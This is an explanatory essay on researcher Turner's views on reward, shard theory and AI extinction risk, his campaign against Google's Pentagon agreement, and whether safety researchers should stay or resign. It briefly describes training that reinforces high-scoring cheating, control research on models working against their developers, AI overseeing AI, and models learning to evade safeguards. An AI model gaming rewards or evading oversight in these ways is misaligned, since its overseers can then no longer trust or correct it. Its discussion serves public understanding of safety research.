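He objects to how the 2021 paper uses the word "reward". In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a score for the results, and is adjusted so that whatever produced a high score becomes more likely. The paper treats that score as the program's goal. Turner came to think this was a mistake, and he sums up his view as "reward is not the optimization target". The score is a tool for changing the program, and the program need not end up pursuing the score or even representing it.

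For example, parents might praise a boy whenever he shares his toys. He may grow up to want praise, to care about his friends, or to share only when adults are in the room. Nobody can tell which from the parents' rule alone. They would have to observe the boy.

In early 2023, Turner and his colleagues looked inside a network that had learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In one maze, the mouse seemed drawn to both the cheese and the right-hand side of the maze. The researchers made a steering vector for cheese and subtracted it from the network's internal activity, and the mouse went right and ignored the cheese. They could also often send the mouse to a place they chose, by setting a single number halfway through the network to 5.5. Turner had expected the network to have several goals that depended on the situation, and he concluded that it did.

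A mouse in a maze is weak evidence about a system like Gemini. Turner's argument about reward is also less reassuring than it may sound, because training will reinforce cheating that earns a high score whether or not high scores are the model's goal. His point makes it harder to predict what goals a trained system will have, which is a problem for confident optimists as well as for Shapira.

### Many motives instead of one goal

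In 2022 Turner and another researcher, Quintin Pope, built these ideas into shard theory. They thought the classical arguments about AI risk had gone wrong by asking what *the* goal of an AI would be, since people don't have a single goal. To predict how a woman will behave when she sees her mother again, people ask how the last visit went, whether she is shy and whether she will be tired, rather than working out the best way for her to achieve some lifelong aim. Turner and Pope proposed that trained networks similarly have many learned motives, or "shards", that become active in different situations and together determine what the system does.

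This matters for Shapira's second claim because it changes how good alignment has to be. If a very capable AI pursues a single goal as far as it can, a small error in that goal could be fatal. An AI with many motives might behave acceptably even if some of them were bad, as long as enough of the others included concern for human welfare. Turner described alignment as "a game of inches", in which every improvement helps.

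But he may be too hopeful about how such a mixture would behave in unfamiliar situations. In his own example, people care more about a friend they can see, because they learned to care about that friend in person. An AI might likewise treat people well in the situations its developers trained it on and much less well elsewhere. A superintelligent system would probably encounter many situations that nobody had trained it for.

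In 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly right, but he said that he and Pope had never developed its more interesting parts. He wished he had set out its claims one by one so that critics could test them, and had called it a "frame" instead of a theory. He also found it harder to apply to chatbots than to agents, and had difficulty saying what the shards of Gemini Pro would be.

Shapira knew this side of the argument from debating Pope on Twitter in 2023. He released a recording in March 2026 titled "AI Alignment Is Solved?!" In the *Doom Debates* episode list, he credits Pope with making survival "slightly less impossible to imagine".

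Turner gave up this kind of debate at the end of 2022. He was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and his fellow researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that it achieved little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to explain his theory when they asked how he had done it. That advice led to steering vectors. With his public warnings in 2026, Turner returned to the kind of argument he had given up.

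### Where the two men differ

Turner does not appear to dispute Shapira's first claim, that superintelligence is coming soon. He wrote in 2024 that he had once expected human-level AI to take longer, arriving through robots and simulated games.

They differ most on the second. Turner thought the shorter road was "much friendlier and softer" because AI systems learned language and human concepts first. By 2024, his early worry that a cleaning robot might smash vases in its hurry seemed quaint to him. A robot built on a language model would recognize that its owner wanted the vases intact, and if it broke one, the cause would probably be clumsiness. He thought that simply asking such systems to check with people before taking drastic actions might work.

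In March 2026, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued the opposite view on Shapira's podcast, saying that the next generation of AI would not be as friendly as Claude. Whether he is right depends largely on how developers build it. A model that learns mostly from human writing picks up human ideas about what people want. The more it learns by trial and error on difficult tasks, the less its behaviour has to resemble that writing, and the weaker Turner's reassurance becomes. Turner wrote it in 2024, before AI companies had gone far in training language models as agents.

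Shard theory has little to say about Shapira's third claim, since it describes the motives of a single system and not competition among many. A critic who refuted only the second claim would still have to deal with the third. Some invented figures show how much that could matter:

| Invented probabilities | Shapira's 50% | Turner's one in three |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives soon | 80% | 80% |
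| If so, people fail to align it and everyone dies | 50% | 22% |
| If they do align it, everyone dies anyway | 25% | 25% |
| Overall chance that everyone dies | 50% | 33% |

In the first column, the overall figure is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 0.5. Someone could think alignment is less than half as likely to fail as Shapira does and still put the chance of extinction at one in three. Neither man has published a breakdown like this, and their totals aren't strictly comparable. Turner's is for human extinction within ten years, whereas Shapira gave no deadline for his 2024 "doom" figure, and people use that word for a range of disasters.

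The estimate Turner gave in New Delhi is far closer to Shapira's than to Hanson's, so he is not an optimist by ordinary standards, even though he criticizes the classical arguments.

### The estimate in New Delhi

Turner told the summit that AI could cause this outcome without anyone instructing it to, which is the usual worry about misaligned AI. He also said the danger "depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes, so the one-in-three estimate was about a future that people could still change.

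Such numbers express a degree of belief, since there is no record of past extinctions to calculate them from. Turner has long put numbers on his beliefs. In January 2023, when he had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be important for language models. Other researchers could check that prediction within a year or two, and dozens of follow-up papers supported it. Nobody can check a one-in-three chance of extinction this way, and ten safe years would be the more likely outcome even if the estimate were right.

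The Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran also covered the speech, reporting in *अगले 10 सालों में इंसान को खत्म कर सकता है AI* (2026) that Turner raised the rivalry between AI companies and the use of AI to oversee other AI. Rivalry gives each company a reason to cut corners on safety, and raising it brings Turner closer to Shapira's third claim. Overseeing AI with AI is appealing because people cannot read everything that millions of copies of a model write, but an overseer trained with the same methods as the model it checks may share its faults.

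In the summer of 2024, Turner mentored a team of junior researchers who developed another way to keep control of a model. Their method, gradient routing, confines what a network learns from certain data to a chosen part of the network. If developers trained a model this way on texts about making poisons, they could later delete that part and, ideally, leave the rest intact. The team found that the method worked even when they had labelled only some of the relevant data. Turner relies on the same idea in his Framework, where he calls for removing most abilities from models on isolated networks.

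In New Delhi, he proposed slowing the largest training runs to give safety researchers more time. Such a limit would not affect most AI work. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, which also makes them easier to monitor than ordinary research. But companies can make a model much more capable without a record-breaking run, by improving their methods or training an existing model further. A limit based on size would therefore have to tighten over time to keep having the same effect.

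Turner appealed to the leading companies, but his own experience at Google gives reason to doubt that they would keep to a voluntary slowdown. When he announced *Why I Left Google DeepMind* on X, he wrote that pledges of conscience "often vaporize on contact with power". A company that promised to slow down would face the same pressure from rivals and governments as one that promised not to build weapons.

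### Has he changed his mind?

Turner's emphasis has changed more than his beliefs. His 2024 reflections are mostly about bad arguments for AI risk, and they give no probability of extinction to compare with his new one. But he never treated the risk as imaginary. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says he had long appreciated Stuart Russell for taking existential risk from AI seriously when no other prominent academic did. He also warns in that essay about unmonitored AI on military networks.

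He had also joined a public argument about extinction a few weeks before the summit. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that almost everyone there and at OpenAI saw a decent chance of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant reported that other safety researchers confirmed they were worried too, and linked to a post from Turner's account as an example (*The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, 2026). Merchant summarizes the researchers' posts collectively, so it is unclear from his article whether Turner accepted Coxon's timetable, which is much shorter than ten years.

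Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, does not believe that AI will exterminate humanity, and thinks what the companies are already doing is bad enough. A reader who agreed with Merchant could still share Turner's objections to the Pentagon agreement, but accepting Turner's estimate in New Delhi requires much more trust in his judgement about the future.

It is unclear what work Turner has done since June. He does not appear to have announced a new employer, and in October EconoTimes still described him as a former Google DeepMind research scientist. While at the company, he also mentored new alignment researchers through MATS, a training programme, where his group was known as Team Shard. He could continue mentoring without a job at an AI company, but he has not publicly confirmed that he has.

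## Did the campaign and the resignation change anything?

Turner's campaign probably made some Pentagon officials slightly more wary of Google, but it did not stop the agreement or, as far as outsiders can tell, win any binding limits. At least three other people have since left Google citing its military work, and their reasons do not depend on his. The clearest change in Google's own conduct came in November 2026, when it promised not to enforce a gag clause against former staff in Britain, but that promise followed two other researchers' resignations.

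### The Pentagon's doubts about Google

On 18 March the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks said this was because the company had given up Project Maven in 2018. A former official said the amicus brief for Anthropic, which several leading Google researchers had signed nine days earlier, had added to the concern. Some officials in the Trump administration feared that Google might accept broad military use of its AI and then "bow out again".

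Turner believes he contributed to this hesitation, since he recruited nearly half of the Google DeepMind signatories and asked Dean, whose name officials were most likely to recognise, to sign. But Protect Democracy would presumably have filed the brief without him, and Maven had given officials a reason to distrust Google eight years earlier. Turner probably made a small difference to how some officials felt.

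It is harder to show that this mattered. Turner wanted Google to refuse the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's doubts could only delay a deal that Google still wanted. The deal may have been delayed, since reporters had described the two sides as close to an agreement in late February. But contract talks often run late, and Turner could not use the extra weeks to get a decision on the Framework. Google signed less than six weeks after the *New York Times* report, on terms that appear weaker than OpenAI's.

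The doubts may even have worked against Turner, because an official who fears that a supplier will back out has a reason to ask for wording that stops it from interfering later. The clause denying Google a veto does this, but no public evidence connects it with the brief, and the Pentagon wanted to be free of interference from every supplier.

Google had already been offering Gemini for classified work for nine months when Turner began his campaign against the Pentagon agreement. Google Cloud announced on 28 May 2025 that the Pentagon's Impact Level 6 now covered its isolated systems and that customers could use Gemini there and at the top-secret level, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

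Turner may have had more influence on his colleagues. The April letter to Pichai drew more than twice as many signatures as his petition to Dean, and his posts and private approaches could have made some people more willing to sign. But other employees organised the letter, and news of the agreement would have brought in signatures after 27 April.

### The people who left over military work

When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement: René Mayrhofer, Google's director of Android platform security. Mayrhofer had announced his resignation in June, before the essay appeared, and planned to work out his notice until August.

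Mayrhofer told colleagues in a farewell note that leaving had become "unavoidable" after Google signed, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). He also complained that management had quietly given up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy its AI models use. He described himself as a pacifist who had decided long ago not to "personally work for militaries engaging in offensive warfare", according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*. He regarded strictly defensive work as somewhat different.

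Mayrhofer's objection goes further than Turner's. Under Turner's Framework, Google could have helped an army plan an offensive as long as a person properly judged each attack. Mayrhofer would presumably have refused that work too, so he might still have left even if Google had adopted the Framework and the Pentagon had accepted it.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind resigned in October. One was Andreas Kirsch, who had called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" in the spring, according to Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). EconoTimes reported that Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for using AI responsibly in military and classified settings. Turner's complaint is similar, but he says Kirsch reached his view of Google DeepMind's governance independently.

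The other was Sofia Liguori, who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. Her protest began when she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, months before Turner's. Her main concern then was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes a letter in which Liguori asked her team how it could work on "AI for good" without discussing Nimbus. A senior manager refused her request to raise it at a team meeting.

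The Pentagon agreement finally led her to resign. She stopped work the day after the news, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she rejected the military contracts, but she also said she no longer believed that Google's technology would do more good than harm, and called the race to deploy AI agents in present-day society "a terrible idea". A binding ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have met only part of her objection.

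According to EconoTimes, the BBC also found that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but did not say how many. Axios had already reported in August that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the agreement.

Not every prominent departure from Google DeepMind in 2026 belongs on this list. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Employees who spoke to Nolan attributed such exits to rivals' generous offers, frustration at falling behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in a company about to go public. They also described 60-hour weeks and burnout. Anthropic was the one leading laboratory that had refused the Pentagon's terms, but that doesn't show Jumper went there for that reason.

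### Jeff Dean's departure

Dean gave a different reason for leaving in August. He and three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were starting Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Its systems would propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again thousands of times, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. In June, Dean had told graduating students that he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999", which led him to Google.

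Dean did not leave as an opponent of Google. Pichai said Dean and Ghemawat were leaving on good terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Google is also an investor in Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)).

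Turner's essay came out three weeks before the announcement. Four senior researchers would probably have needed longer than that to plan a company and agree on an investment from Google, so the essay is unlikely to have been the cause. The Pentagon agreement itself is harder to rule out. Dean had more than three months to think about it, and it might have made leaving easier for someone who already wanted to start a company, though nothing he has said publicly supports this.

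Turner wrote that Dean was honouring his 2018 pledge by leaving, whatever his motive. That is fair if the pledge covers only a signatory's own actions, because Dean no longer improves Gemini for the Pentagon. But Dean left on good terms, without publicly mentioning the agreement, so his departure put no pressure on Google to change it. Turner's plan had depended on Dean threatening to leave before Google signed, when Pichai could still have kept him by refusing the Pentagon.

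The market's reaction gives some support to Turner's view of Dean's value. Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% on the day of the announcement, and SiliconANGLE attributed the fall to the leadership changes. But investors also learned that day that Hassabis was giving up leadership of Google DeepMind, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to Dean.

### Why protest achieved more in 2018

Employees had once forced Google to retreat from military work, and the organisers of the April letter hoped to do it again. The two protests differed in size and in what they asked Google to give up:

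| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military work | One project, analysing drone footage | Any lawful classified use of Gemini |
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | About 600 by the signing, about 1,000 by early May |
| Resignations | Several or dozens, depending on the report | Four named people and an unknown number of others |
| What protesters asked for | An end to the contract | A refusal of all classified work |
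| Google's response | It let the contract lapse and banned weapons work | It signed and defended the agreement |

In May, a Fortune reporter asked current and former employees why their influence had shrunk. One of them, Laura Nolan, the engineer who had resigned over Maven, said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers, and that companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought might even replace engineers. An employee who fears being laid off is less likely to sign a letter, and the company has less reason to worry if that employee quits.

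She added that technology workers had never organised effectively because companies had treated them so well. In 2018 they could do without a union because Google needed them and other employers wanted to hire them. When that advantage shrank, they had little other leverage.

Google had also become better at containing protest. It closed the internal forums that staff had used in 2018 and restricted some of what they could post. According to Breese, Liguori says she shared news articles about Nimbus in internal channels and the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against "aggressive language". Google did not suppress all criticism, since Turner could attack the Pentagon's demands in an internal channel. But many of his colleagues had not heard about the agreement, so they could not protest against it.

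The biggest change since 2018 was probably outside Google. Maven was a single contract that Google could let expire, and the Pentagon had not threatened to blacklist the company for doing so. By 2026, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing its terms, and other competitors had already accepted terms similar to Google's. Managers could therefore tell staff that the terms were normal and that refusing them was dangerous, arguments that would have been less persuasive in 2018.

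Pressure could still change a military contract in 2026, as it did at OpenAI. After OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, employees objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Nolan reports that Sam Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. On 2 March the company published stronger terms on surveillance.

Google faced no comparable reaction from customers. A boycott of ChatGPT threatens OpenAI's main product, while Google earns most of its money elsewhere. Google also signed two months later, when the public had already argued about such contracts. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope "people have moved on and this is the new normal". Turner kept his campaign inside the company and avoided journalists until Google signed, which may have helped him with senior managers but left him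 with little public pressure to draw on.

A few employees still had a lot of influence in 2026. According to an engineer who spoke to Nolan, Google was offering some staff large retention and equity bonuses while rivals tried to hire them. That fits Turner's reasons for relying on Dean, but Turner struggled to find someone with that influence who would use it against the agreement.

### What has happened at Google since July

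Google's reorganisation in August probably made a campaign like Turner's harder to repeat. Turner could appeal to Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive, who had signed the 2018 pledge. Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, does not have that title and works at Google's headquarters in California. Engineers told Nolan that power was moving there from London and that the laboratory was losing some of its separate identity. Google disputed this and said Google DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom.

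Google is also moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will lose its independence and the access it needs to detect threats. The team may end up answering to Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, who defended the Pentagon agreement to staff. But it might also hear about contracts earlier, because it would be closer to the people who handle government relations. It is not publicly known whether the team helped review the Pentagon agreement.

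The union campaign in Britain has lasted longer than any of the petitions. On 5 May staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, and the CWU said the staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military (AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026)). The Pentagon agreement prompted the request, but their campaign goes back to February 2025, when Google dropped its ban on weapons work. Turner began his campaign almost a year later, so it didn't start theirs.

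By August, Google had declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and had offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. According to Nolan, the two sides already disagreed about which staff the unions would represent. Google said the process was at an early stage and that it was negotiating in good faith.

Even if the unions win recognition, they might not gain a say over Google's work with the Pentagon. British law lets a union seek recognition when an employer refuses it, but recognition won that way covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Google would not have to negotiate about its customers. A recognised union could still organise staff more effectively than a petition, and it would continue after its founders left.

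Google has stood by its procedures. According to EconoTimes, it told the BBC after the October resignations that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. The Principles no longer ban weapons, so a contract can pass this review and still permit the uses that worried Turner. Turner had tried to raise concerns with the Framework and never got an answer.

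Congress had started work on bills to limit military AI during Anthropic's dispute, months before Turner published his essay, so the essay did not prompt them. It does give supporters of such bills another example of a company accepting weak terms.

The employees who resigned in October did get Google to make a change. Their departures led colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and they found a clause barring them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Liguori had spoken out despite being bound by the clause. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

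In early November Google said it would drop the restriction for new employees. It did not change existing contracts, but an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force this reversal. That promise is weaker than deleting the clause, because later management could change its mind, and Google staff have seen the company withdraw commitments before.

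With the change, a British researcher who resigns over a future contract can explain why with less fear of a lawsuit, and colleagues who stay are more likely to hear the reasons. The change does not give employees any control over what Google sells to the Pentagon.

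## Should safety researchers stay at AI companies or resign?

Safety researchers have good reason to stay while the company still acts on their advice, and to leave once it doesn't or once the job means breaking a promise. It can be hard to tell when the company has stopped acting on their advice, because managers may keep listening politely long afterward.

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or complain and try to change it from within ("voice"). Turner used voice until Google signed the agreement in April, then resigned in June.

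A credible threat to resign gives an employee's complaint more weight, because managers who ignore it might lose the person who made it. But when leaving is easy, an organisation can lose the people most likely to complain. In Hirschman's example of a failing state school, the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools, though they would also have fought hardest to improve the old one. If the researchers most troubled by military work all resign, managers will hear fewer complaints about it.

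Hirschman also discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in the government. Their colleagues let them state their doubts, came to expect those doubts, and discounted them in advance. By staying whatever happened, the officials had given up their strongest means of influence, the threat to resign in protest. Yet he understood why they stayed. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, unlike a customer who changes shops and no longer has to care about the old shop's bread. Similarly, a researcher who fears what a company's AI might do would still have reason to fear it after resigning.

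### The case for staying

Some safety work can only happen inside a company. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of very advanced AI, described this work to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025. A single version of Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer may unexpectedly damage something else, so even when outsiders publish a promising method, employees have to fit it into Gemini.

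Shah said his team usually knows what it should do and mainly struggles to get it done. He called company safety teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level" to make AI safe. He also said that Google tests its models before every launch for harms such as inciting violence, and that it won't release a model that does badly enough on those tests.

Shah was recruiting for his team at the time, so he had a reason to stress its importance. But he also thought the outside research most useful to Google DeepMind came from Redwood Research, which studies how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its developers. That example supports the case for resigning, because it shows that a researcher who leaves can still influence Gemini if someone inside the company takes up the idea.

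Another reason to stay is that a successor may care less. If everyone with scruples about military work leaves, managers will replace them with people who have none, and fewer employees will object in the next dispute. One reader of *Why I Left Google DeepMind* worried that as AI safety gains status, it will attract more people who won't do the right thing when it matters.

But almost anyone can use this argument about almost any job, including an engineer who builds targeting software. It justifies staying only if the person would do something that a replacement would not, so it doesn't apply to someone who intends to keep quiet and carry on.

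Insiders can also block harmful projects or report them. An internal ethics review probably helped end Google's part in the Pentagon's drone contest, and such reviews need employees willing to object. Turner could warn managers about the agreement in March only because he still worked at Google. This reason to stay is weaker for classified work, because most Google employees will never learn what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

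Demis Hassabis has made a broader case for influence from within. He told his biographer that he had wanted the talks over DeepMind's independence to produce "trustless" arrangements, which would keep AI safe whether or not the people in charge deserved trust. When those talks failed, he put the same energy into earning Google's trust, or "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He expected that this would put him "at the table" to help decide safety questions when they came up, and that he and Google's leaders would come to know each other through shared successes. He described the change as growing up, from idealist to realist, "but hopefully still with your values".

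This argument has considerable merit. An executive whom Sundar Pichai trusts can raise a problem early and in private, even one that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. If Hassabis talked Google out of a bad project that way, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Turner grants that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse than the agreement Google signed.

Shah also distrusts fixed commitments. He gives the example that a few years ago, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since reversed, because a model might learn from such writing how to play a malicious AI or get around its developers' safeguards. A company that had promised to add this writing to its training data would now have to break its promise or make its models less safe. Shah would rather see the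 effort go into expert oversight of the companies.

Shah's example concerns a method, which new evidence can show to be mistaken. But progress in machine learning gives signatories of the 2018 pledge no obvious reason to change their minds about using machines that decide to kill. Shah was also talking about technical safety commitments, almost five months before Google signed the Pentagon agreement, so his remarks don't show what he thinks of it.

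### The case for leaving

When colleagues say they should stay and steer, Turner replies, "What steering?" He asks when their seat at the table would win a binding concession if it could not win even one at so clear a red line. Hassabis had been at the table for every contract Turner describes, yet the terms were close to the worst Turner had imagined possible.

This is strong evidence against relying on Hassabis, but weaker evidence about whether insiders in general can influence a company's decisions. Hassabis defended working with governments and may well have wanted the agreement. If so, we don't know what he could have achieved by opposing it. The outcome would instead suggest a different danger, that people who spend years winning a company's trust come to share its views. Turner mentions that this can happen when executives' self-image becomes tied to the company, which makes its mistakes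 harder to admit.

Trust in one leader also doesn't transfer well to the next. Since Koray Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August, he has had to build his own standing with Pichai on such questions, and staff who relied on Hassabis's values have had to learn Kavukcuoglu's.

Andreas Kirsch made this objection in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Turner cites it as an independent case for his conclusion that Hassabis has achieved too little from his position. Employees can't check whether their trust in a leader is justified if nobody has to report what the leader did with it. After publishing the essay, Kirsch publicly criticised the company's governance for some months while working there, then resigned in October.

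Turner contrasts Google DeepMind with Anthropic, where he says "ethics won", but readers of his essay disagreed about why. One credited Anthropic's legal structure, which puts its mission ahead of profit and gives independent trustees the final say. Another doubted that this structure would have been enough, since a company that wants a loophole can usually find one and the Pentagon would have been glad to help. If the second reader is right, Anthropic held firm because its leaders chose to. That explanation is uncomfortably close to Hassabis's view that good people matter more than good rules. Turner draws the narrower lesson that society can't count on such people to stand firm.

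Staying also has a drawback for people who signed the 2018 pledge. Turner warned that others will take their next commitment less seriously. This fits Hirschman's theory, because signatories who stay have made their threat of exit less credible and so weakened their voice. Pichai, for example, would have less reason to worry the next time a group of signatories objected to a contract. The argument doesn't apply to people who never signed anything, and it may persuade some to take Shah's advice and avoid firm commitments.

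Leaving also lets people speak more freely. Turner avoided journalists during his campaign, partly out of consideration for Jeff Dean, and named the people who had disappointed him only after he left. But he didn't have to resign to attack the agreement publicly, which he had already done on X as an employee. And a former employee's knowledge soon goes out of date. Turner can describe how Google handled his proposal in April, but if the company is renegotiating the contract now, he knows no more about it than any other outsider.

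A resignation can also discourage people from applying to the company. A young computer engineer commented under the essay that working at Google DeepMind had been a long-held dream "till now". Losing one applicant would hardly affect Google, but its AI teams depend on people with scarce skills, who would be harder to recruit if the company had a reputation for breaking promises.

### One decisive person or ten

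Turner had rejected a group threat because Pichai could break up the group with retention bonuses. He gave no probabilities, but invented ones can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose ten senior researchers agree to resign together if Google signs, and each has an 80% chance of following through. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten follow through is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Each would have to be about 98% reliable for the group to match the 80% chance of one person acting alone.

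The single person would be the better bet if their threat had more than about a 13% chance of changing Pichai's mind, even if ten simultaneous threats were certain to change it.

The comparison depends on two assumptions, that all ten are needed and that each decides independently. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Invented arrangement | Chance that the threat holds |
|---|---|
| One person | 80% |
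| Ten people, all needed, deciding independently | 11% |
| Ten people, any seven enough, deciding independently | 88% |
| Ten people, all needed, with decisions linked by trust | 61% |

In the last row, the ten trust one another three times out of four, and each then has a 98% chance of holding firm. When trust breaks down, that chance falls to 26%. Each person still holds firm 80% of the time overall, but because they now tend to hold firm or give in together, the group survives far more often than it would if their choices were independent.

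Colleagues influence one another and can give each other courage as well as doubts. Assuming that they decide independently also ignores the employer, who can choose whom to approach and would start with the person most likely to give in.

Large groups of employees sometimes stay united when they threaten to resign. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He was back within days. Microsoft had offered to hire the employees, so they risked little by leaving, and they could see how many others had signed. They were also defending the company's commercial future and the value of their own shares. Employees who oppose a lucrative contract have none of these advantages.

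Turner's plan had a different weakness, because it depended on Dean and Turner did not expect him to agree. The 80% in the table assumes a person who has already decided to act. If there was only a one in ten chance that Dean would make the threat and stick to it, relying on him was no better than relying on the fragile group of ten. The senior colleagues who had offered to support Dean improved the odds a little, and since the plan did not depend on them, it could still have worked if some of them had backed out.

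### Hinton, Coxon and the dismissals at OpenAI

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak frankly about the dangers of AI. He had also left the United States in the 1980s because he disapproved of military funding for AI research. When he left Google, he wasn't trying to force a decision on the company, and he said at the time that it had acted responsibly. He could speak independently after he left, and his reputation meant that people listened. Leaving doesn't appear to have hurt him, and he won a Nobel Prize the following year.

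Because Hinton had already left Google, he could criticise the company in an interview when it dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, but he could not threaten to resign over the decision. In June 2026 he said that only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies. Turner quotes this remark and asks where that pressure was in February, when Anthropic faced the Pentagon's ultimatum. A former employee may stay silent despite being free to speak, though Turner had planned to reach Hinton through other people and does not say whether his request arrived.

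Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people than Turner's. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, rather than on safety. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his thread on X had 173 million views by 25 September, and cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. Several company leaders then endorsed finding ways to pace AI development, though more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already asked for this in July.

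Coxon's warning was simpler than Turner's complaint about contract wording, and it concerned everyone's survival. Support from people who had not resigned also strengthened it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows his post with 40 million views and the Coxon post he was answering with 24 million. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and spoke well of it, so readers could less easily dismiss him as disgruntled than Coxon, who had left.

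Turner joined in, writing that many researchers did believe they were building something that could kill everyone, and that it had been his "day job to think about how to stop that".

Employees who speak up without leaving face another criticism. Zeteo asked what had taken them so long, and whether it wasn't Hubinger's own job to produce the missing plan. That is a little unfair, since nobody can solve a scientific problem on demand. But someone who says the danger is that great and keeps working for a company that adds to it owes the public an explanation. Hubinger's post only begins to give one, by saying that he thinks Anthropic is trying.

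The hostility that followed Coxon's exit came largely from outside Anthropic. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that several lines of attack on AI safety advocates, such as calling them a "doomer cult", became much more common straight after the resignation. Many of these attacks came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, and others came from commentators with no known ties. Johnston searched for accounts promoting these attacks, so his figures can't show how much of the wider criticism was organised, but they suggest that a researcher who resigns publicly should expect opponents besides their former employer.

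OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is the clearest warning about the risks of speaking up from inside a company, although the facts are in dispute. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers reject that account and say OpenAI puts its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside body that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

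If OpenAI is right, the case shows only that safety researchers must follow the same confidentiality rules as everyone else, but if the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for raising concerns through what they took to be a proper channel. Their colleagues don't know which account is true, and the cautious ones will probably say less. The three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

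A critic who is fired can no longer threaten to resign, choose when to leave, or ask for something in return for staying. Google does not appear to have punished Turner or Kirsch for their public criticism of the company. It may have tolerated the criticism, or judged that firing them would draw more attention to it.

### When each choice is stronger

A threat to leave is most effective before the company has decided, and when it comes from someone the company badly wants to keep. Dean was in that position until 27 April, but Turner never was. If Turner had resigned in March, Google would have lost one research scientist and the campaign would have lost its organiser. By June the contract was signed, so he had nothing left to organise against, and his resignation could at most make the next contract harder for Google to sign.

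Employees without much leverage of their own can speak up collectively instead of quitting. A union like the one Google DeepMind's British staff are seeking would make individual critics harder to single out.

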